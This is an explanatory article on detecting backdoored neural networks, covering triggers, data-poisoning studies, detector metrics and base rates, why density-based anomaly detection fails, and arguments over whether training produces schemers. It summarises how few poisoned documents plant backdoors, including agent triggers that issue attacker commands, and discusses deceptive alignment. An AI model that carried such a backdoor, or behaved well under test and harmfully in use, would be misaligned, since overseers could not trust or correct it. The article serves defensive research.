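# Detecting backdoored neural networks and what distinguishes their parameter regions

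## What is a backdoored network, and what does it mean to detect one?

A backdoored neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but switches to some other behaviour when its input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or condition. The backdoor, also called a trojan, is the hidden rule that links the trigger to that behaviour. An attacker may have planted the rule, or a fault in training may have produced it. In both cases, tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal the backdoor, so detecting it requires other evidence from the network's parameters, its responses to unusual inputs, or its internal activity as it runs.

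### Parameters and training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, write it as $F_\Theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a vector $y$, such as one probability for each class the image might belong to. The computation runs through layers. Layer $i$ multiplies the numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before it by a matrix of weights $w_i$, adds a vector of biases $b_i$ and applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$:

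$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The activations $a_i$ depend on the input. The weights and biases make up the parameters $\Theta$, which stay fixed after training. The number of layers, their sizes and the choice of $\phi$ are part of the architecture, which the designer chooses before training.

A network with $D$ parameters is a list of $D$ numbers, or one point in a $D$-dimensional space called parameter space. Every point in this space is a network, though nearly all of them compute nothing useful. Two networks with the same architecture differ only in their position in the space. For a large language model, $D$ is in the billions.

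Training searches this space by repeatedly shifting the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. Finding the best possible point is intractable in general, as Gu and colleagues note, so practitioners rely on heuristics. Because the starting point is random, and usually the order of the examples is too, two runs with different random seeds end at different points even if the resulting networks are equally accurate. A training process (architecture, data, optimiser and a randomly chosen seed) therefore defines a probability distribution over final parameters, and a finished network is one draw from it.

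How much the weights of trained networks differ from one another depends on where training starts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence community's research agency had thousands of clean and backdoored networks built and paid teams to tell them apart. Networks that the programme trained from scratch had significantly different weights. When it fine-tuned copies of one published model, meaning it trained them further, the weights changed very little.

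### What a backdoor does

A backdoored network is a point in parameter space, and the standard test for accepting a network does not distinguish it from its neighbours. In Gu and colleagues' formal account, a user holds out a validation set of examples not used in training and accepts any network whose accuracy on it reaches a target. Let $P(x)=1$ if an input carries the trigger and $P(x)=0$ otherwise. The attacker wants parameters that reach the target accuracy and also give, for every $x$ with $P(x)=1$, a different answer from the one a clean model would give, where a clean model is a network trained without a planted backdoor. Because the validation set contains no triggered inputs, reaching the target accuracy does not show whether a network meets the attacker's second condition.

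Their main example is a system that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored network's clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it classified correctly, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a baseline network trained without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. The team then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

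The overall accuracy of 89.3% looks fine, which obscures a loss on some signs. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. A second network, whose trigger was a small picture of a bomb, lost twelve points on speed-limit signs. A user might have become suspicious after comparing these results with those of a network without the backdoor, but most users don't have one.

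In a language model, the backdoor behaviour can be almost anything the model can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia series until a trigger in the text made it switch from English to German. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered generations that switch language. Clean accuracy, defined differently from the traffic-sign study, is the share of untriggered generations that do not switch, whatever the quality of the text. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of generations that stay in the same language when the model is given a string that resembles the trigger but differs from it. Just after the poisoning, the attack success rate was close to 100%, and the other two measures had not fallen in the models they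 checked. This makes a trigger harder to find by chance, since a string close to it may produce no sign of the backdoor in the output.

*Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential paper on defence by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if its trigger is present. The paper distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an unmodified network misclassify them. In its account, an adversarial alteration works for one image, whereas a trigger works on any image to which the attacker adds it. However, Reese and colleagues point out that some adversarial patterns also work across many images, and that when a network misclassifies images containing a patch, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the cause is a backdoor or an adversarial pattern.

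Some triggers work only on certain inputs. Some of the TrojAI networks misbehaved only if the patch was on one class of object, in one part of the image, or of one colour. For others, the trigger was a colour filter over the entire image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible triggers for language models that operate software: a date, a combination of two or three topics, the contents of a web page, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. A detection method that assumes a small patch and a single target class therefore tests for only one of many families of backdoors.

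Matsuoka also distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from hidden instructions in the memory, plug-ins or configuration of the software around it. Both can cause the same misbehaviour, but inspecting the network can reveal only backdoors in the weights.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An outsider can plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into the training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. Someone who runs the training can do more. Gu and colleagues, for example, let their attacker change the training settings as well as the data. Someone with a finished model can edit its weights directly, which takes far fewer examples than retraining, according to Reese and colleagues.

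The remaining route is hypothetical. A model might learn such a rule without anyone intending it, behaving well under test and harmfully once it meets some sign of real use. The literature calls this deceptive alignment. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives this pattern as its reason for studying backdoors. The TrojAI evaluators tried to produce it by rewarding agents in simple simulated environments for turning against an observer. This behaviour did not arise by itself, although the team could easily train it in on purpose, as other researchers did with language models in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Small agents in toy environments are weak evidence about large models either way.

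The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoor poisoning from poisoning that degrades a model across the board, which ordinary performance metrics usually expose. Backdoors need their own detectors because they change behaviour on a small set of inputs and barely affect those metrics.

### Four tasks, and what the defender holds

The word "detection" is used for several different tasks. Wang and colleagues list three goals: deciding whether a network has a backdoor, reconstructing its trigger, and making the backdoor harmless, either by filtering out triggered inputs or by repairing the network. Filtering and repair have little in common, so they are better counted separately, which makes four tasks.

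Judging a model means giving a verdict or score on the whole network, ideally before anyone uses it. Finding the trigger gives much stronger evidence, because anyone can then run the network on the trigger and observe the result, but a failed search proves little unless there is reason to think it would have found a trigger if one existed. Noticing a triggered input happens at run time, when the defender has the advantage that the trigger is somewhere among the inputs she can examine. This may matter a great deal, because UK AISI's agenda raises the possibility that some backdoors are undetectable until the trigger appears.

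Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from detecting one. A defender can skip detection and try removal on every model, but Reese and colleagues report that this always reduces accuracy on clean inputs, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

How well a defender can do the other three depends on what she has access to. At minimum, she has query access, also called black-box access, which lets her send inputs and see outputs. Among attackers who probe commercial services this way, NIST distinguishes those who see the model's numerical scores from those who see only its final answer, and the same difference matters to a defender. If she has the weights, she can also read the activations, calculate how each output responds to small changes in the input, and examine the parameters themselves. Wang and colleagues assume the defender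 has the weights, some computing power and a set of clean data (correctly labelled ordinary inputs). They do not assume she has the original training data, which a buyer of a finished model seldom sees.

Two further resources make detection easier. The first is the base model, the published model that someone fine-tuned or edited to make the suspect one. A defender can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only the difference, and TrojAI found that this made detection significantly easier. The second is a set of networks labelled as clean or backdoored, from which a defender can learn what tends to distinguish the two. Defenders outside research rarely have such a set. TrojAI released 1,000 labelled networks for its first round, on image classifiers, in June 2020, and 12 for a round on language models in April 2024. It reduced the number partly to make the test more realistic.

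### Measuring a detector

Most detectors return a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags, or of clean inputs for a run-time detector. The detection rate is the share of backdoored cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

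TrojAI first graded detectors by cross entropy, which compares the probability a detector assigns with the truth and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Teams spent much of their effort adjusting and capping their probabilities, even though their detectors often had the right verdict already. TrojAI then switched to the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

It also takes no account of how common backdoors are, and the value of an alarm depends heavily on that. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 models:

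| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

The detector raises 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 8%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

About half of the 19,264 networks in the TrojAI collection had backdoors. With $\pi = 0.5$, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A result on a balanced benchmark can therefore make a detector look far more trustworthy than it would be on a public repository where nearly every model is clean. An alarm is still useful when only 0.1% of models have backdoors, because it raises the probability of a backdoor to 8%, enough to justify a slower examination of that model. A model that passes is about ten times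 less likely to have a backdoor than it was before the test.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have this problem. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to 1% of clean models and ranks every other clean model below every backdoored one. Its AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a backdoored model also flags that 1% of clean models. If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored, at most about 9% of the models it flags will be backdoored.

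At that base rate, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for even half of its alarms to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would have to run the detector on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The largest test set in any TrojAI round had 504 models, including backdoored ones. False positives were a problem throughout the programme, and many came from networks that simply made mistakes.

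The figure of 1 in 1,000 is illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. In the published demonstrations, researchers backdoored the networks themselves, and Matsuoka warns against treating these results as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. A defender has to choose her own starting estimate, and can reasonably set it higher for an anonymous re-upload of a popular model than for the original.

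## Does a low probability under training show that a network is backdoored?

A defender who needs a starting estimate could ask how often training produces a backdoored network at all. Let the harmful region $H$ be the set of parameter settings whose network behaves normally on ordinary inputs and harmfully on some trigger. For a training process $T$ that ends at parameters $\theta$,

$$P(H) = \Pr_{\theta \sim T}[\theta \in H]$$

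is the share of runs that would end in $H$ if she repeated the process many times with new random seeds.

A network's low probability under training does not show that it is backdoored, even if $P(H)$ is very small for honest training, because individual benign networks are improbable too. For a network known to come from $T$, $P(H)$ is the share $\pi$ of backdoored models in the formula for correct alarms, so a smaller $P(H)$ makes the network more likely to be clean.

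### Three probabilities

$P(H)$ is easy to confuse with two other quantities.

| Quantity | What varies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $P(H)$ | The training run | How often does this process produce a network with some backdoor? |
| Probability of one network | The training run | How often does this process produce this network, or one that behaves almost exactly like it? |
| Trigger probability | The inputs in use | How often does this finished network meet its trigger? |

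*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the first and last can differ. The researchers trained language models from scratch on text that included a small share of poisoned documents, then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When a trigger appeared, the agent could issue a command of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a string of characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in routine work on that company's computers. A network with either backdoor lies in $H$, but the first trigger may never appear unless an attacker supplies it. Estimating the trigger probability means sampling rare inputs to one finished network, and the estimate doesn't measure how likely training was to produce that network.

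### Every trained network is improbable

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put a number on the improbability of one ordinary network. Their example was Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They asked how likely it is that a random draw from its initialisation distribution, which supplies the starting weights before training, would already behave like the trained model. "Like" meant an average difference of at most 0.01 nats in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next piece of text and grows as their predictions separate. Their estimate was

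$$\Pr(\text{Pythia 31M}) \approx \frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}},$$

or 1 in a number with 360 million zeros. They compare this to guessing one particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. Nothing is wrong with Pythia 31M.

This is the probability under initialisation, not training. Training moves the weights towards low loss, so it must reach networks like Pythia 31M far more often than random initialisation does, though nobody knows how much more often. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would approximate the probability that training produces that behaviour, but they leave it to future work. They also say it is unclear how accurate their estimates are. Still, two training runs with different seeds practically never end at the same weights, so the probability of any exact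 network under training is also tiny, whether or not it has a backdoor.

The estimated probability also depends heavily on the tolerance. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the estimate changed roughly as the tolerance raised to the power $n/2$, where $n$ is the number of parameters. For a model with 31 million parameters, making the tolerance ten times smaller would add about 15 million zeros after the decimal point, even though the model would be the same.

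Coarse descriptions have the opposite effect. $H$ includes networks with every possible trigger and every kind of harmful behaviour, so its probability is a sum over all of them. Suppose that one training run in a million ends in $H$, and that one in $10^{1000}$ lands within 0.01 nats of a particular benign network. $H$ is then $10^{994}$ times more probable than the neighbourhood of that benign network, so comparing the two probabilities would single out the benign network as the anomaly.

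Comparing one small neighbourhood with another avoids this mistake. Experiments are needed to determine whether backdoored networks have smaller neighbourhoods than clean ones. Even if they do on average, a defender needs to know how strongly a given size counts as evidence of a backdoor, and that requires comparing two processes.

### Comparing two processes

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, every sequence of heads and tails has the same probability, about 1 in $10^{30}$, including 100 heads in a row. But 100 heads would make people suspect the coin and a jumbled sequence wouldn't, because a two-headed coin would always produce 100 heads and never a jumbled sequence.

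The same reasoning applies to networks. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that a network came from a clean training process, $B$ the hypothesis that it came from a process that plants a backdoor, and $o$ anything the defender observes, such as the weights, some outputs or a detector's score. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{\Pr(B \mid o)}{\Pr(C \mid o)} = \frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(C)} \times \frac{\Pr(o \mid B)}{\Pr(o \mid C)}.$$

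The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the network is backdoored than if it is clean. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999. An observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of a backdoor at 0.1%, even if the observation had a probability of one in a billion under both hypotheses. A ratio of 100 raises it to $100/(100+999)$, or about 9%, and even odds require a ratio of 999. The detector considered earlier had a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so each alarm had a ratio of 90, and about 8% of its alarms were correct.

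A small invented example shows what goes wrong when a detector looks only at the clean side. Suppose that some measurement on a network has three possible results:

| Result | Share of clean models | Share of backdoored models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94% | 49.5% | 0.53 |
| Medium | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| High | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

A high result is the rarest among clean models, but a detector that flags high results catches only 0.5% of the backdoored models while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging models at random. A detector that flags medium results catches half of the backdoored models at a false positive rate of 5%.

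The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, generalises this. Among all tests with a false positive rate of at most $f$, the one with the highest detection rate flags observations whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold and, if necessary, chooses randomly whether to flag those exactly at the threshold. Flagging an observation $o$ adds $\Pr(o \mid C)$ to the false positive rate and $\Pr(o \mid B)$ to the detection rate. The defender therefore gets the highest detection rate by flagging observations in decreasing order of $\Pr(o \mid B)/\Pr(o \mid C)$ until the false positive rate reaches $f$.

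There is also a ceiling on what any test can achieve. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(B, C) = \max_A \,\bigl|\Pr(o \in A \mid B) - \Pr(o \in A \mid C)\bigr|.$$

A detector raises an alarm on some set of observations $A$. Its detection rate $t$ is the probability of $A$ under $B$, and its false positive rate $f$ is the probability of $A$ under $C$, so $t - f$ cannot exceed $\mathrm{TV}(B, C)$. In the table, this distance is 45 percentage points, and a detector that flags medium results achieves $t - f$ equal to it. If the distance were only 5 points, no detector with a false positive rate of 1% could catch more than 6% of backdoored models.

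The distance between the distributions two processes produce depends on what the defender can observe. The processes may give almost identical distributions of outputs on ordinary inputs but quite different distributions of weights. Even a large distance doesn't guarantee a usable test, because computing the likelihood ratio may take too long to be feasible. Cryptographic constructions of backdoors exploit this difficulty.

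A likelihood ratio also requires a specific alternative hypothesis. $B$ has to represent some way of making backdoored networks, with particular triggers, behaviours and methods, and a test that is optimal against one attacker may be useless against another. TrojAI's labelled networks define an alternative through examples, because they are sampled from a clean process and from backdooring processes that the programme chose. A defender might prefer a detector that flags whatever is unusual for clean training, without assuming how backdoored networks are made.

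### Why "unusual" depends on the coordinates

A defender could estimate the probability density (probability per unit of volume) of final parameters under clean training and flag every network whose density falls below a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this method can fail even when the density estimate is perfect. Their worked examples are mostly simple distributions in one to three dimensions, but the mathematics applies to any continuous quantity, including network weights.

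Suppose that a number $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere and 0.1 is exactly as typical as 0.9. Now record $x^2$ instead. The new number carries the same information, since anyone can recover $x$ from it, but the density at the point that represents 0.1 is now nine times the density at the point that represents 0.9. If one records $\sqrt{x}$, the density at 0.1 becomes a third of that at 0.9. Volume is what changes: squaring squeezes together the values near zero and spreads out those near one. In general, if $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates,

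$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1},$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches volume around $x$.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any distribution and any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is a change of coordinates after which the density at every point equals its score. A change of coordinates can therefore put the points in any order of density, including the reverse of the original, or give them all the same density so that none looks unusual. In two or more dimensions, it can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution, so agreeing on a standard distribution such as a Gaussian does not solve the problem.

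Two neural networks can compute the same function but have very different probability densities. Many networks use the ReLU non-linearity, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Take a tiny network that computes $w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$. Tripling $w_1$ and dividing $w_2$ by three gives exactly the same output for every $x$. But if the initialisation draws both weights from a standard Gaussian, the density at $(1, 1)$ is about 35 times the density at $(3, \tfrac{1}{3})$. A detector with a threshold between the two densities would flag the second network and pass the first, even though they behave identically. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) used the same rescaling to show that a minimum of the loss can be made much sharper without changing the function the network computes.

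The default coordinates for a network's weights are the numbers stored in its file. The architecture and software conventions determine which of several equivalent descriptions those numbers give, and neither was chosen with backdoors in mind, so a defender has no particular reason to measure density in these coordinates. A density threshold in them may still happen to work, but only because backdoored networks differ from clean ones in a way that shows up in those coordinates, and establishing that requires comparing the two groups.

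Le Lan and Dinh describe two quantities that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The first is the probability of a whole region, which stays the same because a change of coordinates moves the region along with its points. $P(H)$ is such a probability, but someone must first choose the region to measure. The second is the ratio of two densities at the same point. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Using this ratio requires specifying the distribution that anomalies follow, which here is the hypothesis $B$. They also cite a result that no test can distinguish a known distribution from a completely unspecified alternative better than chance.

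### How few documents change $P(H)$

$P(H)$ is a property of the training process, and a small change to that process can change it greatly. The clearest evidence is a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested. For the main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each combination of settings. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. The increase at the end of training exceeded 200 with 250 or 500 documents, but no attack succeeded with 100.

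The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but backdooring them took no more poisoned documents. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

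These experiments come closer than most to measuring a change in $P(H)$, because they repeat training with different seeds. There were 24 models at each number of documents. If each group is treated as one sample, 24 successes out of 24 imply with 95% confidence that the probability of this backdoor is above 88%, and 0 out of 24 imply that it is below 12%. Each combination of model size and data had only three runs, and three successes imply only that the probability is above 37%. The experiments also measure something narrower than $P(H)$, because the team tested each model only for the trigger they had planted. A model that failed to learn that trigger might still respond to another.

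Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. More training on clean text did weaken their language-switching backdoor, and how fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

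A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive three stages of clean post-training. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text for their main models. After post-training, they gave each model about 1,000 triggered requests, with 32 attempts at each. With the file-path trigger, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. With the rare-character trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Models trained without the poison never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on requests without a trigger. The success rates measure the share of requests on which the attack worked, not the share of training runs that produce a backdoor, and requiring only one success in 32 attempts is an easier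 standard than the attack success rate in most other studies.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend with size. Its attack shifted which of two named entities a model preferred, without using a trigger. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that clean post-training acts directly on a general preference, which affects many ordinary answers, but rarely affects a rule that applies only when a trigger is present. The two studies also used different training procedures, so comparing them can't settle the question.

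A defender seldom knows which process trained a network. If she calculated $P(H)$ from the documented recipe for one of Souly and colleagues' models, without knowing about the 250 poisoned documents, her result would apply to a different process from the one that produced the model. She is unlikely to discover the mistake from the model's ordinary performance. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how performance on clean text degrades as the share of poisoned text grows, but it measures the degradation against a matched clean model, which a buyer doesn't have.

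### Forecasting before training

$P(H)$ is useful to a developer who controls the training process because it doesn't depend on inspecting a finished network. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* calls for theories that could forecast when a training set-up is likely to produce scheming or other harmful behaviour. With such a theory, a developer could change the learning rate, the data or the architecture before paying for training and before any harm occurs. According to the agenda, no concise, predictive theory of this kind exists yet.

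Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe one candidate framework, singular learning theory, which treats training as approximate Bayesian inference. It starts from a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ over parameters, such as the initialisation distribution, and gives more weight to parameters with a low loss $\ell_n(w)$ on $n$ training examples. The probability of a region $U$ of the parameter space $W$ is then

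$$p_n(U) = \frac{\int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int_W e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}.$$

A region can be probable because its networks fit the data well or because it contains a great many adequate networks. For two regions around solutions $u$ and $v$, and under technical conditions, the comparison comes down approximately to

$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx n\,(\ell_v - \ell_u) + (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n,$$

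where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower for broader, simpler solutions. The first term favours the better fit and the second the simpler solution.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to show how training could favour a simple, misaligned shortcut over the more complex behaviour the designers wanted. If the shortcut's loss is worse by 0.01 and its $\lambda$ is lower by 10, the shortcut is more probable until $n$ reaches about 9,100, after which the intended solution is. With enough data the designers get what they specified, but they can't determine from the formula in advance how much data they need.

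The formula also suggests why a fixed number of poisoned documents might suffice. Let $u$ be a backdoored solution and $v$ a clean one. Without poisoned examples, both fit the data equally well, and the backdoored solution is at a disadvantage if its extra rule makes it more complex. Suppose the data include $k$ poisoned examples, and the backdoored network predicts each of them better by an amount $g$. The average loss then differs by $kg/n$, which the formula multiplies by $n$ to give $kg$. The difference in the first term therefore doesn't depend on the total amount of data, which affects the comparison only through $\log n$ in the second term. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion training tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) raises $\log n$ by about 13%, which an experiment with 100, 250 and 500 documents could not detect. This calculation is rough and assumes that model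 size doesn't change the other terms. It also assumes that training follows the Bayesian formula, but Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior.

### The dispute over counting arguments

The best-known attempt to reason about a $P(H)$ without measuring it concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. A schemer that acts harmfully only when it sees a sign of real opportunity would lie in $H$. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a counting argument for taking this possibility seriously. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn the same reward with almost any long-term goal, since behaving well serves all of them for now. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, so, other things equal,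 we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith also gives a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. They consider a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. More than $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions answer all 992 correctly, and the proportion of those that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Such networks generalise to new problems, although counting functions would predict that they learn to add only on their training examples. An inability to generalise badly doesn't explain this, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues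 deliberately trained image classifiers that were nearly perfect on the training data and close to chance on new images. They found these classifiers near the good networks in parameter space.

Belrose and Pope locate the error in the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance calls for equal probabilities. The result depends on what one counts. A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if the chord is chosen by two random endpoints, 1/2 if by a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if by a random midpoint. Counting goals, functions or weight settings may likewise give three different answers about schemers, and none has to match the distribution that training produces.

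That is a good reply to the strict argument, but it doesn't show that schemers are improbable. One commenter on the post objects that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space not designed to favour them, so the count should at least shift one's initial estimate. The post's writer agrees that counting can provide some evidence, but says it should carry less weight the further it is from how systems are actually trained. He gives the example of counting all possible DNA sequences, which would suggest that animals smarter than a mouse hardly ever have legs, because the count leaves out natural selection.

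The comparison with overfitting is also limited because a schemer, by hypothesis, passes the tests that developers would use to select against it. Overfitting is visible on held-out data, so researchers could spend decades keeping the architectures and training methods that avoided it. Belrose and Pope give a separate reason to expect few schemers, which is that trained networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. The poisoning experiments show that a few hundred training examples can override any such tendency, but they don't show what happens when no examples push towards a trigger, which is the case Carlsmith is concerned with.

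Repeating the training could in principle give an answer. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 ends in $H$, a developer would need about 3,000 runs with no backdoored networks. She would also need a reliable way to tell whether each network had a backdoor.

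## Do ordinary networks have triggers too?

Many ordinary networks have triggers that nobody planted. Researchers who search clean image classifiers often find a small pattern that forces a chosen wrong answer on most images. A backdoored network therefore can't be defined as one that has such a pattern, yet some detectors use that definition. Trigger inversion searches over inputs for a pattern that acts as a trigger. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues describe the usual rule, which is that the defender marks the model as malicious if the search succeeds. In their own detector, the search succeeds if the reconstructed trigger works on more than 80% of inputs.

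### Patterns that work on clean networks

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of slight pixel changes that makes a clean network misclassify almost any image. One way to find it is to add a random pattern to a batch of images, calculate which way each pixel of the pattern should move to increase the network's errors, move it slightly in that direction, and repeat, keeping every change too small to notice. The network's weights don't change. The equivalent for language is a universal text trigger, a word or phrase that changes a model's answer when added to most texts. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that adding the word "tomatoes" to test reviews changed a downloaded film-review classifier's verdict on 90% of them.

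They use the term "natural backdoor" for a weakness in a normally trained network that works like a planted backdoor. A fixed change to the input produces a chosen wrong answer, while a person would still give the original one. A universal perturbation need not lead to any particular answer and has to be nearly invisible, whereas a natural trigger can be as visible as a sticker. In their formal definition, a network $f$ that is accurate on ordinary inputs has a backdoor if there is a transformation $g$ with

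$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),\,y_t)\bigr] \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\bigl(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\bigr) \le \beta.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network gives the target answer $y_t$, so the first condition requires the trigger to work on most inputs. The second limits how much the trigger changes an input. The function $h$ converts the original and changed inputs into a suitable representation, and $\Phi$ measures the distance between them, for example as the number of changed pixels. This limit is a proxy for human judgement, which nobody can write as a formula. Neither condition depends on how the network came to respond to $g$.

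Tao and colleagues searched 56 downloaded models, most of them image classifiers, for natural counterparts to 20 types of planted backdoor from the literature. They found 315 counterparts, with at least one in every model. In one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the target class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture.

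They also searched 20 clean networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each network they tried five or six target classes and reported the highest success rate. For patches, these rates averaged 88.3% and ranged from 75.9% to 95.5%. If a success rate above 80% were the only test, 17 of the 20 clean networks would count as backdoored. But not every type of planted backdoor had a natural counterpart. Subtly warping the image succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average.

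The total of 315 depends on how loose the limit $\beta$ is. One type of trigger replaces half the image with half of a picture from another class, and its average success rate was 99.95%. It is not obviously a mistake for a network to classify an image as "airplane" when half of it shows an airplane.

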